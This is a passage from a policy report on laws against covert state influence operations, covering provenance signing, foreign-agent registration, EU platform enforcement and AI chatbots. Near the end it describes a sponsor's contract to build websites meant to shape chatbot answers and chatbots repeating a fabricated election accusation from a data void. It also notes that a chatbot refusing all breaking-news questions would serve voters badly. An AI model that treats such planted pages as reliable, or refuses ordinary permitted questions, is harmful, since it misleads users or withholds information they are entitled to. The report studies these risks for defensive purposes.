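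Many of the people most at risk work without a reliable internet connection. *Media Integrity and Authentication* finds that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and recommends secure hardware inside the device. It also proposes showing viewers how secure the signing was. This would give viewers accurate information, but it could make a witness with a cheap phone seem less credible than a state broadcaster with a professional camera.

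Paquin (2026) writes in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that platforms may soon flag or prioritise media with a verified origin. Witnesses who stay anonymous for their safety would then reach fewer people. Rules should therefore forbid courts, platforms and public bodies from treating the lack of a signature as evidence that footage is fake.

### Proving what is authentic or marking what is fake

A rule can ask the makers of synthetic content to mark it, or help honest publishers to sign what is real.

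| | Marking fakes | Signing authentic content |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | AI companies and people who publish AI content | Publishers, public bodies and camera makers |
| How a covert state defeats it | Uses an unmarked model or removes the mark | Steals a key, controls a certifier or tricks a trusted signer |
| What viewers may infer from absence | The item is real | The item is suspect |
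| Who suffers from that inference | People deceived by an unmarked fake | Witnesses and small outlets that do not sign |

Signing works better than marking against a state that breaks the rules because it does not need that state's cooperation. If an election office signs every announcement, a hostile service can still publish a fake one, but it cannot produce the office's signature without stealing or fraudulently obtaining the means to sign. Both are harder than downloading an unmarked model. Signing would not have stopped the Talarico video, whose supposed speaker was a private person with no history of signed statements. It protects institutions that speak often and have names people recognise.

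In the illustrative set of 1,000 items, suppose that publishers sign 400 of the 800 real ones and nobody labels the 200 synthetic ones. The 600 unsigned items include all 200 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned item is synthetic rises from 20% to 33%, and an honest witness who cannot sign loses credibility. If platforms also label 180 of the fakes, only 20 of the 420 items with neither a label nor a signature are synthetic, or 4.8%. This protects the witness better, but it still leaves the violator more credible than with no labels at all.

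Both marking and signing burden small publishers. An outlet that labels an AI illustration may lose readers. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies in which engagement fell for labelled content. To sign its work, an outlet has to obtain and renew a certificate, guard the key, and use publishing software that does not strip the manifest. A large broadcaster can spread this work over thousands of items, but a village newspaper with two employees cannot. An attacker who stole the key could also publish under the outlet's name.

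Press associations could reduce the burden on their members by running a shared signing service, with a separate certificate for each outlet so that one stolen certificate does not discredit the others. Governments would be tempted to attack such a service, which is a reason to have several and to keep them independent of ministries. Cameras will also become easier to use for signing, because California will require manufacturers to offer a provenance option on recording devices produced for sale there from 2028.

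Ministries, election offices and state broadcasters should be the first required to sign their content, because they have the staff for it and their compliance is easy to check. Small publishers should be free to join once the tools are cheap enough, and should lose nothing by staying out.

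## Disclosure mandates aimed at hidden sponsors

Signatures and watermarks would not have revealed that Russians employed the researchers in the Dark Clark operation, because the researchers were real people writing real articles. A disclosure mandate can require the sponsor's name. Drafters know that a covert service will not give it, but the mandate makes concealment an offence. A prosecutor then has to prove that someone worked for a hidden foreign sponsor, but not that any message was false.

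In 2022, American prosecutors charged Pierre Girgis, a dual US and Egyptian citizen, with acting as an unregistered agent of the Egyptian government and accused him of tracking its opponents in the United States. According to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, he eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, distributing material for Egypt without a conspicuous statement saying so. The offence did not require prosecutors to establish whether the material was accurate.

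### Foreign agents in the United States

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda, requires the label that Girgis left off. Its drafters hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, as FARA.us' *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* recounts. Anyone who acts in the United States as the agent of a "foreign principal" must register with the Justice Department, file the contract and label the material. Covered work includes political activity, publicity, handling money for the principal and approaching officials on its behalf. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* gives the maximum penalty for a wilful violation as five years in prison or a $250,000 fine.

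A second statute, section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors usually reserve it for conduct that resembles espionage but have also used it against propaganda. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes a defendant named Wang, whose "U.S. News Center" posed as a local news site for Chinese Americans and ran content from the Chinese government without disclosing the source.

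Section 951 applies only to agents of governments and officials, but under FARA the principal can also be a foreign company or a private individual, as Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains. OpenAI could not firmly tie either Dark Clark or Bogus Bylines to a government, and a FARA case would not have needed that link. However, *FARA* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, warns that the law is so broad that a literal reading could require think tanks, universities, charities and ethnic associations to register for routine work.

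FARA exempts much ordinary business, but the exemptions narrow quickly when a foreign state benefits. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) summarises an opinion in which the Justice Department told the American subsidiary of a foreign state broadcaster to register, although the company had promised only non-political cultural and educational programmes. The department reasoned that the broadcaster served the state's strategic goals, such as persuading emigrants to return.

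Proving that someone is secretly acting for a government remains hard. Prosecutors accused Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, of acting for the Chinese government, and in December 2025 the jury deadlocked on every count. The prosecutors had access to her workplace and communications. They would have far less evidence against someone who lives abroad and owns a fake account.

### Enforcement since 2025

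For decades, FARA carried little threat of prosecution. The Justice Department brought seven criminal cases under it between 1966 and 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*. Prosecutions increased after Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under both laws to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had supplied many of the earlier cases. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) observes that, read literally, the policy covers operations that take information out of the United States but may leave out those that bring information in, which include propaganda campaigns.

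In practice, the change has been less drastic than the memo suggested. Mayer Brown found that most pending prosecutions went ahead. The exception was Congressman Henry Cuellar, who was accused of taking bribes to favour Azerbaijan. Prosecutors dropped his foreign-agent charges because of the memo. FARA.us reports that a Miami jury convicted former congressman David Rivera of FARA offences in May 2026. But these defendants had mostly lobbied officials or sold their access to them, so the convictions are weak evidence of the risk to someone who runs fake accounts.

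Bondi wanted more civil enforcement instead. But in a civil FARA case, a court can order someone to register and cannot impose a fine, so a hidden agent who loses only has to do what the law already required. In September 2026 the Justice Department publicly warned that undisclosed agents still faced prosecution, which Wiley took as a possible sign of more cases. A month earlier the department had said it was considering a final rule that would widen the commercial exemptions and clarify how to label digital media, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). Advertisers and influencers need clear labeling rules. Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025) reports that lawyers at a FARA conference complained that they had no clear guidance on social media.

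### Britain's register and its small numbers

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme started in July 2025 and has two tiers. The political tier covers anyone whom a foreign power directs to carry out political influence work in the UK. The enhanced tier covers powers the government considers a particular risk, currently Russia and Iran. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme Goes Live* (2025) explains that this tier includes any activity directed by those powers, including trade, research and attendance at events. Failing to register carries up to two years in prison under the political tier and up to five under the enhanced tier.

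British prosecutors do not have to show that work covered by the enhanced tier was political, but the choice of countries in that tier is itself political. According to DLA Piper (2026), China is not a specified power but is still subject to the political tier, and in March 2026 the government was considering adding certain Chinese state-owned entities to the enhanced tier.

The public sees little of this. According to the government's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme enhanced tier*, officials will not publish most enhanced-tier entries unless they involve political influence. In *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, security minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the public register held 11 registrations on 5 March. A month later he declined to give the number of prosecutions before the scheme's first annual report.

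Five American states have passed their own versions of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, often called "baby FARA" laws. Nebraska's, aimed at agents of foreign adversaries, received no registrations in its first six months (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state may have no such agents, or they may all be hiding. To find out which, an authority has to investigate people who did not register. Without such investigations, mostly honest agents will register. Britain has a useful tool for this, the information notice, which lets the government demand answers from people affected by its registration scheme (*Foreign Influence Registration Scheme information notices*, 2025).

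### Advertisements, bots and elections

The EU's regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, puts duties on the seller as well as the sponsor. Each political advertisement must carry a label and a notice stating who sponsored it, who ultimately controls the sponsor, how much was paid, and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. In the three months before an election or referendum, firms may sell political advertising only to EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote, and organisations based in the EU that no outsider ultimately controls. Fines can reach 6% of a firm's annual turnover.

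Covert campaigns have used advertising before. The Russian operation Doppelganger bought Facebook advertisements that led French and German readers to fake newspaper sites. But neither the Talarico video nor the Iranian articles depended on advertising, so a ban on foreign advertisers would not have stopped them. The ban also led Google and Meta, which cited the difficulty of complying, to stop selling political advertisements in the EU. As a result, parties and charities, as well as foreign services, lost a cheap way to reach voters.

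Bot-disclosure laws require automated accounts to reveal that they are automated. California's, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It allows bots that disclose what they are. The statute defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automatic, so it does not cover an operator who has ChatGPT write comments and then posts them by hand. It would also not cover most commentary on tariffs or data centres, the subjects of the Chinese accounts that OpenAI closed in June 2026, because those issues were not on a ballot. GoLaxy's system, if it worked as described, would count as a bot, but California would still have to find someone to sue.

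American election law has a wider gap. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* notes that the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI in campaign communications, and argues that the commission's authority covers candidates and their agents but not foreign states or firms running AI personas from abroad. This overstates the gap, because the limit to candidates applies only to the rule on misrepresentation, and a separate federal law bans foreigners from spending money on American elections at any level. But in 2011 a federal court ruled that this ban does not cover spending on political issues that does not urge a vote for or against a candidate. That exception would seem to include an AI persona that only argues about tariffs, which also costs almost nothing to run.

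FARA covers only agents who act within the United States, so it does not fill the gap. A technician in Beijing could run a hundred AI personas that pose as Ohio farmers and complain about tariffs. If he spends nothing on an election and employs no one in America, he may owe no disclosure under any federal statute. When the Justice Department took down a Russian network that used AI-generated personas such as "Sue Williamson" in July 2024, it had to rely on laws on sanctions and money laundering. State bot laws apply to some of this conduct, but according to The Regulatory Review, they are among the laws that a federal task force created in January 2026 has orders to challenge.

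### What the filings show

Sponsors who do register leave a useful record. Clock Tower X, an American firm that agreed to build websites for Israel that were meant to influence chatbots, filed a contract that promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract set a target of at least 50 million views a month and aimed most of the content at young people.

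The filing does not show whether any chatbot's answers changed. It also does not help someone who asks a chatbot about Gaza, because the sponsor's label is on the website and a chatbot can drop it when paraphrasing the site. A better rule would require the agent to file the address of every web page built under the contract, in machine-readable form. AI companies could then name the sponsor beside any answer that drew on those pages, or exclude the pages.

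These filings are a poor sample of what states buy because they come from agents who chose to comply, most of them working for governments friendly to the United States. A researcher who relied on them would conclude that Israel pays for this kind of work and Russia does not.

Two American consultants, Barry Bennett and Douglas Watts, ran a covert campaign for a foreign government to disparage its regional rival. The Justice Department's *Recent Cases* reports that in January 2024 they agreed to correct their firm's filings and pay fines of $100,000 and $25,000. This put their real client on the public record, but only after people had already seen the material.

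### Testing the mandates on Dark Clark

The Dark Clark operation targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru, among other countries, Lautman reports. In 2025, Peru passed a law tightening its control of foreign-funded nonprofits. Human rights groups condemned the law because it penalises using foreign money to sue the state. OpenAI, not the Peruvian authorities, exposed Dark Clark.

Suppose that each of these countries had a law like FARA. The people involved would stand as follows.

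| Who | What they knew | Duty to disclose | Could a court convict them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in Russia | Everything | Doubtful, since they acted from abroad; they could be party to a conspiracy | Yes in theory, but no court could reach them |
| "Mia Clark", the named employer | Invented by the operators | None, since no such person existed | No |
| Local researchers | Apparently nothing | Yes on a literal reading, because they worked at a foreigner's direction | No, because the offence must be wilful |
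| Schools that held the events | They believed that education officials had written to them | None | No |
| Newspapers that ran planted stories | Apparently nothing | None, unless someone paid them to publish | No |

Disclosure laws can reach the innocent people working for a hidden sponsor but not the guilty ones. Britain's stricter tier would change little. It lets courts convict someone who ought reasonably to have known that a specified power was directing the work, but a researcher who studied the Indian diaspora for what looked like a small research centre had little reason to suspect Moscow. Lowering the standard further would punish people whom the operation had deceived.

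An American case ended the same way. In 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired well-known right-wing commentators. *Right-wing social media influencers were duped* (Suderman and Swenson, 2024) reports that prosecutors treated the commentators as dupes. Prosecutors charged none of them, and the two Russians remained abroad.

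The mandate could still have some effect if it were enforced against the front organisation itself. A court could order the research centre's site to state who ran the centre, or stop local firms from hosting the site and paying the centre's staff. An authority could also write to the staff with its evidence. Anyone who kept working for the centre would then do so knowingly, and most staff would probably leave. Neither step requires prosecuting anyone, and if a prosecutor later charged the remaining staff, the letter would be proof of what they knew.

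#### Making intermediaries check the sponsor

Hidden sponsors need services from firms that courts can reach, so legislators can require those firms to verify who is paying. Requiring advertising sellers to verify a buyer's identity, rather than just record what the buyer claims, would block a campaign like Doppelganger's or force it to find a local front. The law could also require platforms to make the same check before they pay creators or sell promotion. Neither duty would have affected Dark Clark's articles, which needed no advertising.

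A check at the point of payment looks more promising, because the centre paid salaries. A payment firm that required an identity document for Mia Clark would have forced the operators to forge one or recruit a real person. In the Tennessee case, the indictment described transfers from foreign shell companies, some with notes claiming the money was for electronics. A bank that asked why a media company was being paid for electronics might have found the scheme months earlier. A declaration without any check is weak. According to the same indictment, a commentator who asked who the backer was received a made-up profile of a European banker.

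Checks stop at the first company whose owner nobody can identify, which now happens early in the United States. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to the government, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, rated American ownership transparency "Low" the same year. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, adds that a pending request would allow ownership reports already filed to be disposed of. An advertising seller in Ohio can verify that a Delaware company bought an advertisement without learning who is behind the company.

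Where legislators cannot get a register, they could ask for a sworn statement. Under a rule in force since June 2026, holders of American communications licences must attest whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them, according to the FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026). Requiring a similar statement from anyone who buys political advertising or pays creators above a set sum would give prosecutors a named person to charge if the statement proved false. The threshold should be high enough that a village campaign spending €200 does not need a lawyer. An exile who funds a newspaper from abroad may have good reasons to keep her name from her own government, so the intermediary and the regulator could check the statements without making names public.

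### Laws that silence critics

Russia's 2012 foreign-agent law required nonprofits that received foreign money and took part in "political activity" to register as "foreign agents", a term Russians associate with spying. Parliament later extended the law to media outlets and individuals, and since December 2022 "foreign influence" has been enough for designation, even without foreign money. People designated as foreign agents must put a notice on everything they publish, and may not teach children or hold public office. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered Memorial, the country's best-known human rights group, to dissolve, mainly for leaving the notice off some of its material.

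Disclosure mandates are attractive against states that hide their sponsorship because enforcers do not have to prove that anything published is false. Russian prosecutors relied on the same feature in their case against Memorial. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the freedom of association of 73 organisations by applying its foreign agent law to them.

Georgia's ruling party took a similar route. Its 2024 law required nonprofits and media outlets to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power if they got more than a fifth of their income from abroad, a threshold that much of the country's independent press exceeded. In 2025 the party passed a second law, with prison terms of up to five years, and presented it as a translation of FARA. American courts' narrow reading of FARA, which its American defenders can cite, does not constrain a foreign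 government that copies the text.

Critics can also point to American cases. In 1951 the Justice Department indicted W.E.B. Du Bois and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, for failing to register. A judge acquitted them, but the centre had already closed. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the convictions of members of a Black socialist party and their allies for conspiring to act as Russian agents, although jurors had acquitted them of acting as agents. They got probation and community service. *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), in the socialist weekly The Militant, calls the ruling a blow to constitutional rights. It blames FARA, though the charges came under section 951.

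US policy has moved in the direction critics feared. Seven months after Bondi narrowed criminal enforcement of FARA, a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism directed investigators to pursue FARA charges against nongovernmental organisations and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, foundations or "influence networks". Mayer Brown calls the statute an appealing tool against people whose foreign ties are considered undesirable. The likely targets shifted from covert agents to advocacy groups in 2025, although Congress did not amend FARA that year.

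Drafters have proposed several safeguards:

- The duty applies only when a foreign power directs a particular activity, and a foreign grant alone does not count. Britain uses this test.
- Registration carries no stigma. The British guidance says that a registered arrangement is not necessarily illegitimate and can go ahead.
- A message that makes its foreign sponsor clear needs no separate registration, which the British political tier also allows.
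- The government has to prove its case in court before it can put anyone on a list.
- Penalties fall on the state that runs the operation. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* recommends this because American governments have often used claims of "foreign ties" to suppress dissent.

The most useful safeguard is the direction test, which covers only groups that follow a foreign sponsor's instructions. Most Georgian newspapers and Russian human rights groups took foreign grants but decided for themselves what to publish, so an honest court would clear them. The test also makes investigations harder, because a covert service leaves fewer traces of its instructions than of its payments. Neutral wording helps less than it seems to, because a hostile government and its newspapers decide how the public interprets a register. Punishing only the state sponsor protects citizens, but it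 exempts nearly every defendant a court can reach.

All these safeguards depend on judges who can rule against the government. Where judges can't, a foreign-agent register is more dangerous to the government's domestic critics than to any foreign service, and drafters should leave it out and rely on signed official content and advertising rules that apply to every sponsor. Where courts are independent, the safeguards answer most of the objection if they are written into the statute, so that a new attorney general cannot remove them by memo. The American statute fails this test because it is so broad that whoever holds office can choose its targets.

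A narrower law would separate disclosure from criminal punishment, which FARA combines. Anyone paid by a foreign source to influence politics would have to name the source on the material, and the only consequence of an omission would be an order to add it. Only people who knowingly hide that a foreign government is directing them could go to prison. Under this law, Memorial would at worst have had to correct some web pages. However, prosecutors could no longer threaten an agent with prison when they can prove foreign funding but not a foreign government's involvement. This would have applied to Dark Clark.

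## Duties on platforms and AI companies

Courts may be unable to reach the operator of a covert campaign, but legislators can place duties on the companies that supply accounts, models, advertising, hosting and distribution, as they can on the payment firms that serve hidden sponsors. Few operators own everything they use. Storm-1516 needed an account on X to publish the Talarico video, Dark Clark's managers used ChatGPT for their paperwork, and Doppelganger bought advertisements from Facebook. China-linked groups can write with Chinese models, but they depend on foreign platforms for an audience.

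Governments, including those with their own campaigns to protect, can also pressure these companies. Each duty must still apply when an official asks a company to ignore it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. Companies choose the steps, and one option the Act lists is to mark realistic fakes prominently. *Drowning in AI Slop* describes this as a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, the Commission's election guidance recommends that a label stay on a post when users share it within the same platform.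 Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed a code of conduct that commits them to look for manipulative uses of generative AI. X left the code's predecessor in 2023.

The DSA's wording on fakes is broader than the AI Act's because it covers manipulated images, sound and video whatever the technique. It would cover a clip from a war game that a ministry passes off as combat footage, but not real footage with a false caption, although a platform might still have to deal with that footage as an election risk.

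The duties that open a platform's records are probably more useful against a state than the duty to reduce risk. A platform must keep a public archive of its advertisements, showing who paid for each one, for a year after it last ran. It must also let researchers collect public data such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. With that data, someone outside X could check how many of the views on the Talarico video came from real people. Vetting matters because Dark Clark's front was a research centre, and the next front may apply for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and disclose their funders.

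An outside firm must also audit the platform every year, and the platform, which chooses and pays the auditor, then publishes the audit. The auditor can easily confirm that a risk assessment took place, but will struggle to judge whether the platform underestimated a foreign service, because no accepted measure exists.

### Enforcement against X and TikTok

Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission issued the first on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million two years after opening its investigation. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X sold a blue checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account, kept an unreliable advertising archive, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches concerned what people may post, but all three could help a covert operation,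 which could buy the badge, hide among the advertisements and avoid study.

X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmark and 90 to fix the rest, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission approved X's action plan in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is still contesting the fine. Its holding company asked the EU's General Court in February to annul the decision, according to the official court notice *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (EUR-Lex, 2026).

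The TikTok case, which concerns the vaguer duty to assess and reduce risk, has moved more slowly. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an outsider sympathetic to Vladimir Putin, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied on TikTok. The president then declassified intelligence files that raised suspicions of Russian influence, and the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its records (JURIST, *European Commission orders TikTok to retain information following controversial Romanian election*, 2024). On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the result. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings over whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*).

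*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) identified two processes, a slow one for analysing systemic risk and a fast one for political crises. The slow one has not finished. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting data, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok had by then changed how it detects and labels political accounts. In October 2026, nearly two years after the vote, a fine was still only a possibility, according to the press digest item *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (2026).

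Other work has progressed further. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns users' mental health. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a 2026 review by Sarah K for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, focuses on children's safety and addictive design.

The two cases require the Commission to prove different things. An official can open X's advertising archive and see that it does not work. To fine TikTok over Romania, the Commission must show what TikTok should have foreseen and what a careful platform would have done, while the facts of the campaign remain in dispute. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, then in government, and not to Moscow. The retention order avoided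 these problems because it required no finding about Russia or anyone's speech. It took a few days and preserved the evidence for later use. Drafters could make such orders automatic for every large platform in the weeks around a national vote.

### Do platforms label AI content?

California's duty on platforms is easier to check than the DSA's. From January 2027, its amended AI Transparency Act will require platforms, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in the files they distribute. They must tell users when that data reliably shows that AI made or altered the content or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the details. They may not knowingly remove the data. The penalty for a violation is $5,000 a day.

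A duty to preserve signatures on uploaded content mainly helps honest signers, such as election offices, because covert operators will remove the data before posting. Most platforms now discard signatures on upload.

Several groups have tested how well platforms label AI content when they have no such duty. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI images and videos and counted how many the platforms labeled. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, searched platforms for AI images that other people had posted. *Drowning in AI Slop* did both on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

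| Audit | Method | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | Found AI images among top search results | About half on TikTok; 23% on Instagram, from only 13 posts |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Posted 516 AI items on five platforms over three weeks | 169 items, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
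| *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploads | Posted output from ten AI tools that carried standard provenance signals | 61% |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, public posts | Experts examined 500 of 10,722 posts on risky subjects and identified the deepfakes | 33% of deepfakes had a label from the platform |

The audits covered different platforms and tools, so these figures do not show a trend. But Indicator repeated its own test, and every platform except Instagram improved.

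The last row matters most for a rule aimed at states, because upload tests use files whose makers marked them, and a covert operator would avoid marking files. The deepfakes in the public sample had a median of 160,000 views, so most reached a large audience without a platform label. The 33% labelling rate is probably an overestimate, since experts will have missed some of the best fakes. Labels that creators add themselves are also irrelevant here. In a 2025 study of automated TikTok accounts that *Drowning in AI Slop* summarises, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok 1%.

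Some of the failures look easy to fix. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March test. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, although Meta had recorded the use of AI in a standard metadata field. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload. A law could require platforms to read every widely used format. A regulator could then repeat Indicator's test each month, on all devices, and publish the scores. The test should also include files without marks, because only those show how a platform would handle an operator who made sure its files carried none.

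### AI companies as monitors

An AI company may see preparatory work that a platform could not discover from an operator's public posts. In the June 2026 cases, OpenAI found that the accounts had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and had used it to extract usernames from lists and polish work reports that discussed how the operators avoided detection. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report describes similar uses of its model, Claude. Iranian state propagandists used it to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

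Companies also pass leads to each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to investigate Cambodian scammers and then send information to other firms and the authorities. This kind of sharing would also work for influence operations, where the AI company has the drafts and the platform has the fake accounts.

AI companies still see only part of this activity. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) covers a Russia-origin operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. Its operators had returned and were also trying to make YouTube videos with other companies' tools. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private server has no account to inspect. AI companies also miss human work, such as the Dark Clark articles. OpenAI also describes a "gray zone" of requests within its own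 service, such as translating a text or building a website, that are innocent or abusive depending on their purpose. A threat report therefore shows that an operation existed, but the lack of a report on a country is very weak evidence that it runs none, especially if it has good models of its own.

AI companies also have interests in the debates they report on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes a campaign against data centres, which OpenAI needs. The company's evidence that the accounts were inauthentic may be sound, but readers can't check it because only OpenAI holds the prompts. Letting an independent researcher examine the account data under a confidentiality agreement would remove most of this doubt.

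#### Would a company report its own customer?

OpenAI has not attributed any of the operations described so far to the US government in what it has published about them. In its June report, the company describes its aim as stopping interference by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", which would not obviously include a campaign by the Pentagon. The US government also buys from all the main American AI companies.

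Social media companies sometimes expose their own government's covert accounts, but people designing AI rules cannot rely on them to do so. In 2022 Meta exposed the pro-Western accounts linked to the US military. In 2020, however, according to the Reuters investigation of the Philippine vaccine campaign, Facebook raised the military's fake accounts privately with the Pentagon without telling the public, and the campaign continued. The Intercept reported from internal documents that in 2017 Twitter exempted a list of accounts supplied by US Central Command from its spam checks. Some of those accounts later hid their military connection.

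AI companies may find it even harder than platforms to enforce their rules against governments, because a ministry can run a model on its own classified network, where the supplier's investigators can't see how it is used. Suppliers also know that a dispute with a government can hurt their business. In February 2026, the US defence secretary moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

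A legal duty to report covert influence operations would help because AI companies could no longer choose whom to report. The law might require a company that finds such an operation on its service to report it within a fixed time, whoever runs it, and to preserve the account records. The report should go to a body outside the executive, since a report to the interior ministry is worthless if the ministry runs the operation. If the operation targets another country, the report should also go to a regulator there.

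A reporting duty should not make companies search everyone's conversations. American law on child abuse images offers a model. Companies must report what they find to a clearing house outside the government departments, but they have no obligation to look. The weakness is that a company that stops looking has nothing to report. Twitter used to publish datasets of the state-linked accounts it removed, but stopped after its sale in 2022. Yearly figures on how many investigators each company employs and how many cases they opened would at least reveal which companies had stopped looking.

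### When chatbots have nothing reliable to draw on

People increasingly get their news through chatbots. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) reports that 24% of people, and 40% of those aged 18 to 24, used AI search and retrieval tools weekly by December 2025. These tools are especially weak in the hours after someone invents a claim.

A chatbot with web access searches for pages that match the user's question and writes an answer from them. Most pages on a well-covered subject come from people who checked the facts, but the only pages about a newly invented claim may be the false posts and the sites that copied them. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void. Search engines have had the same problem for years, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they used to return Kremlin propaganda on topics with little authoritative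 coverage. A list of links at least let readers see that every source was an obscure site, which is hidden when a chatbot gives its answer in a single confident paragraph.

That is how Gemini and Copilot came to repeat the Talarico accusation the morning after the video appeared. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards a month earlier, and Microsoft had warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". The void usually closes once reporters publish a rebuttal, so a company that tests its chatbot a week later will find nothing wrong.

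AI companies may also be making voids more common. Şimşek cites research in which users were nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source when Google showed no AI summary, and a forecast that search traffic to publishers will fall by more than 40% within three years. Small outlets are likely to suffer most, and they are the only ones that would check an accusation against many local candidates.

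A duty on chatbots could start with what the Council on Foreign Relations asks of AI companies, which is to flag limited or thinly sourced information, as many search engines do. Asked about Talarico that morning, a chatbot under this duty might have answered that an anonymous account had posted an accusation the previous day and that no news organisation had confirmed it. The duty could go further in a few places:

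- Any source the chatbot cites must contain the claim, which was not true of Google's AI Overview in the Talarico case.
- In the weeks before a vote, the chatbot must not present an allegation against a candidate as established when its only sources are recent posts and pages that copy them.
- The company must keep a channel through which candidates and election offices can report a false answer, and must publish how long it took to respond.
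- A regulator or its contractor puts newly invented claims to each chatbot within a day of their appearance and publishes the results, much as NewsGuard did.

A chatbot could meet most of these requirements by refusing all questions about breaking news, which would serve voters badly, so the test should also count refusals on true stories. The word "reliable" poses a more serious risk. A rule that required chatbots to prefer official sources would let the government fill every gap in information. In Russia in 2022, chatbots following such a rule would have repeated Moscow's account of the Mariupol maternity hospital bombing. Drafters should require several independent sources, without considering whether they are official.

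The DSA also covers AI answers unevenly. Google's AI Overview is part of Google Search, which the Act covers as a very large search engine. Standalone chatbots don't fit neatly into the Act's categories. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI's count for 2025, which is far above the threshold for a very large search engine. A new law should name chatbots that answer from the web, so that regulators don't have to argue that they are search engines.

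### How governments lean on companies

A government can quietly influence platforms and AI companies through their owners. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and Chinese companies own several of the world's largest video and AI services. American companies have government ties too. X now belongs to SpaceX, which depends heavily on US government contracts.

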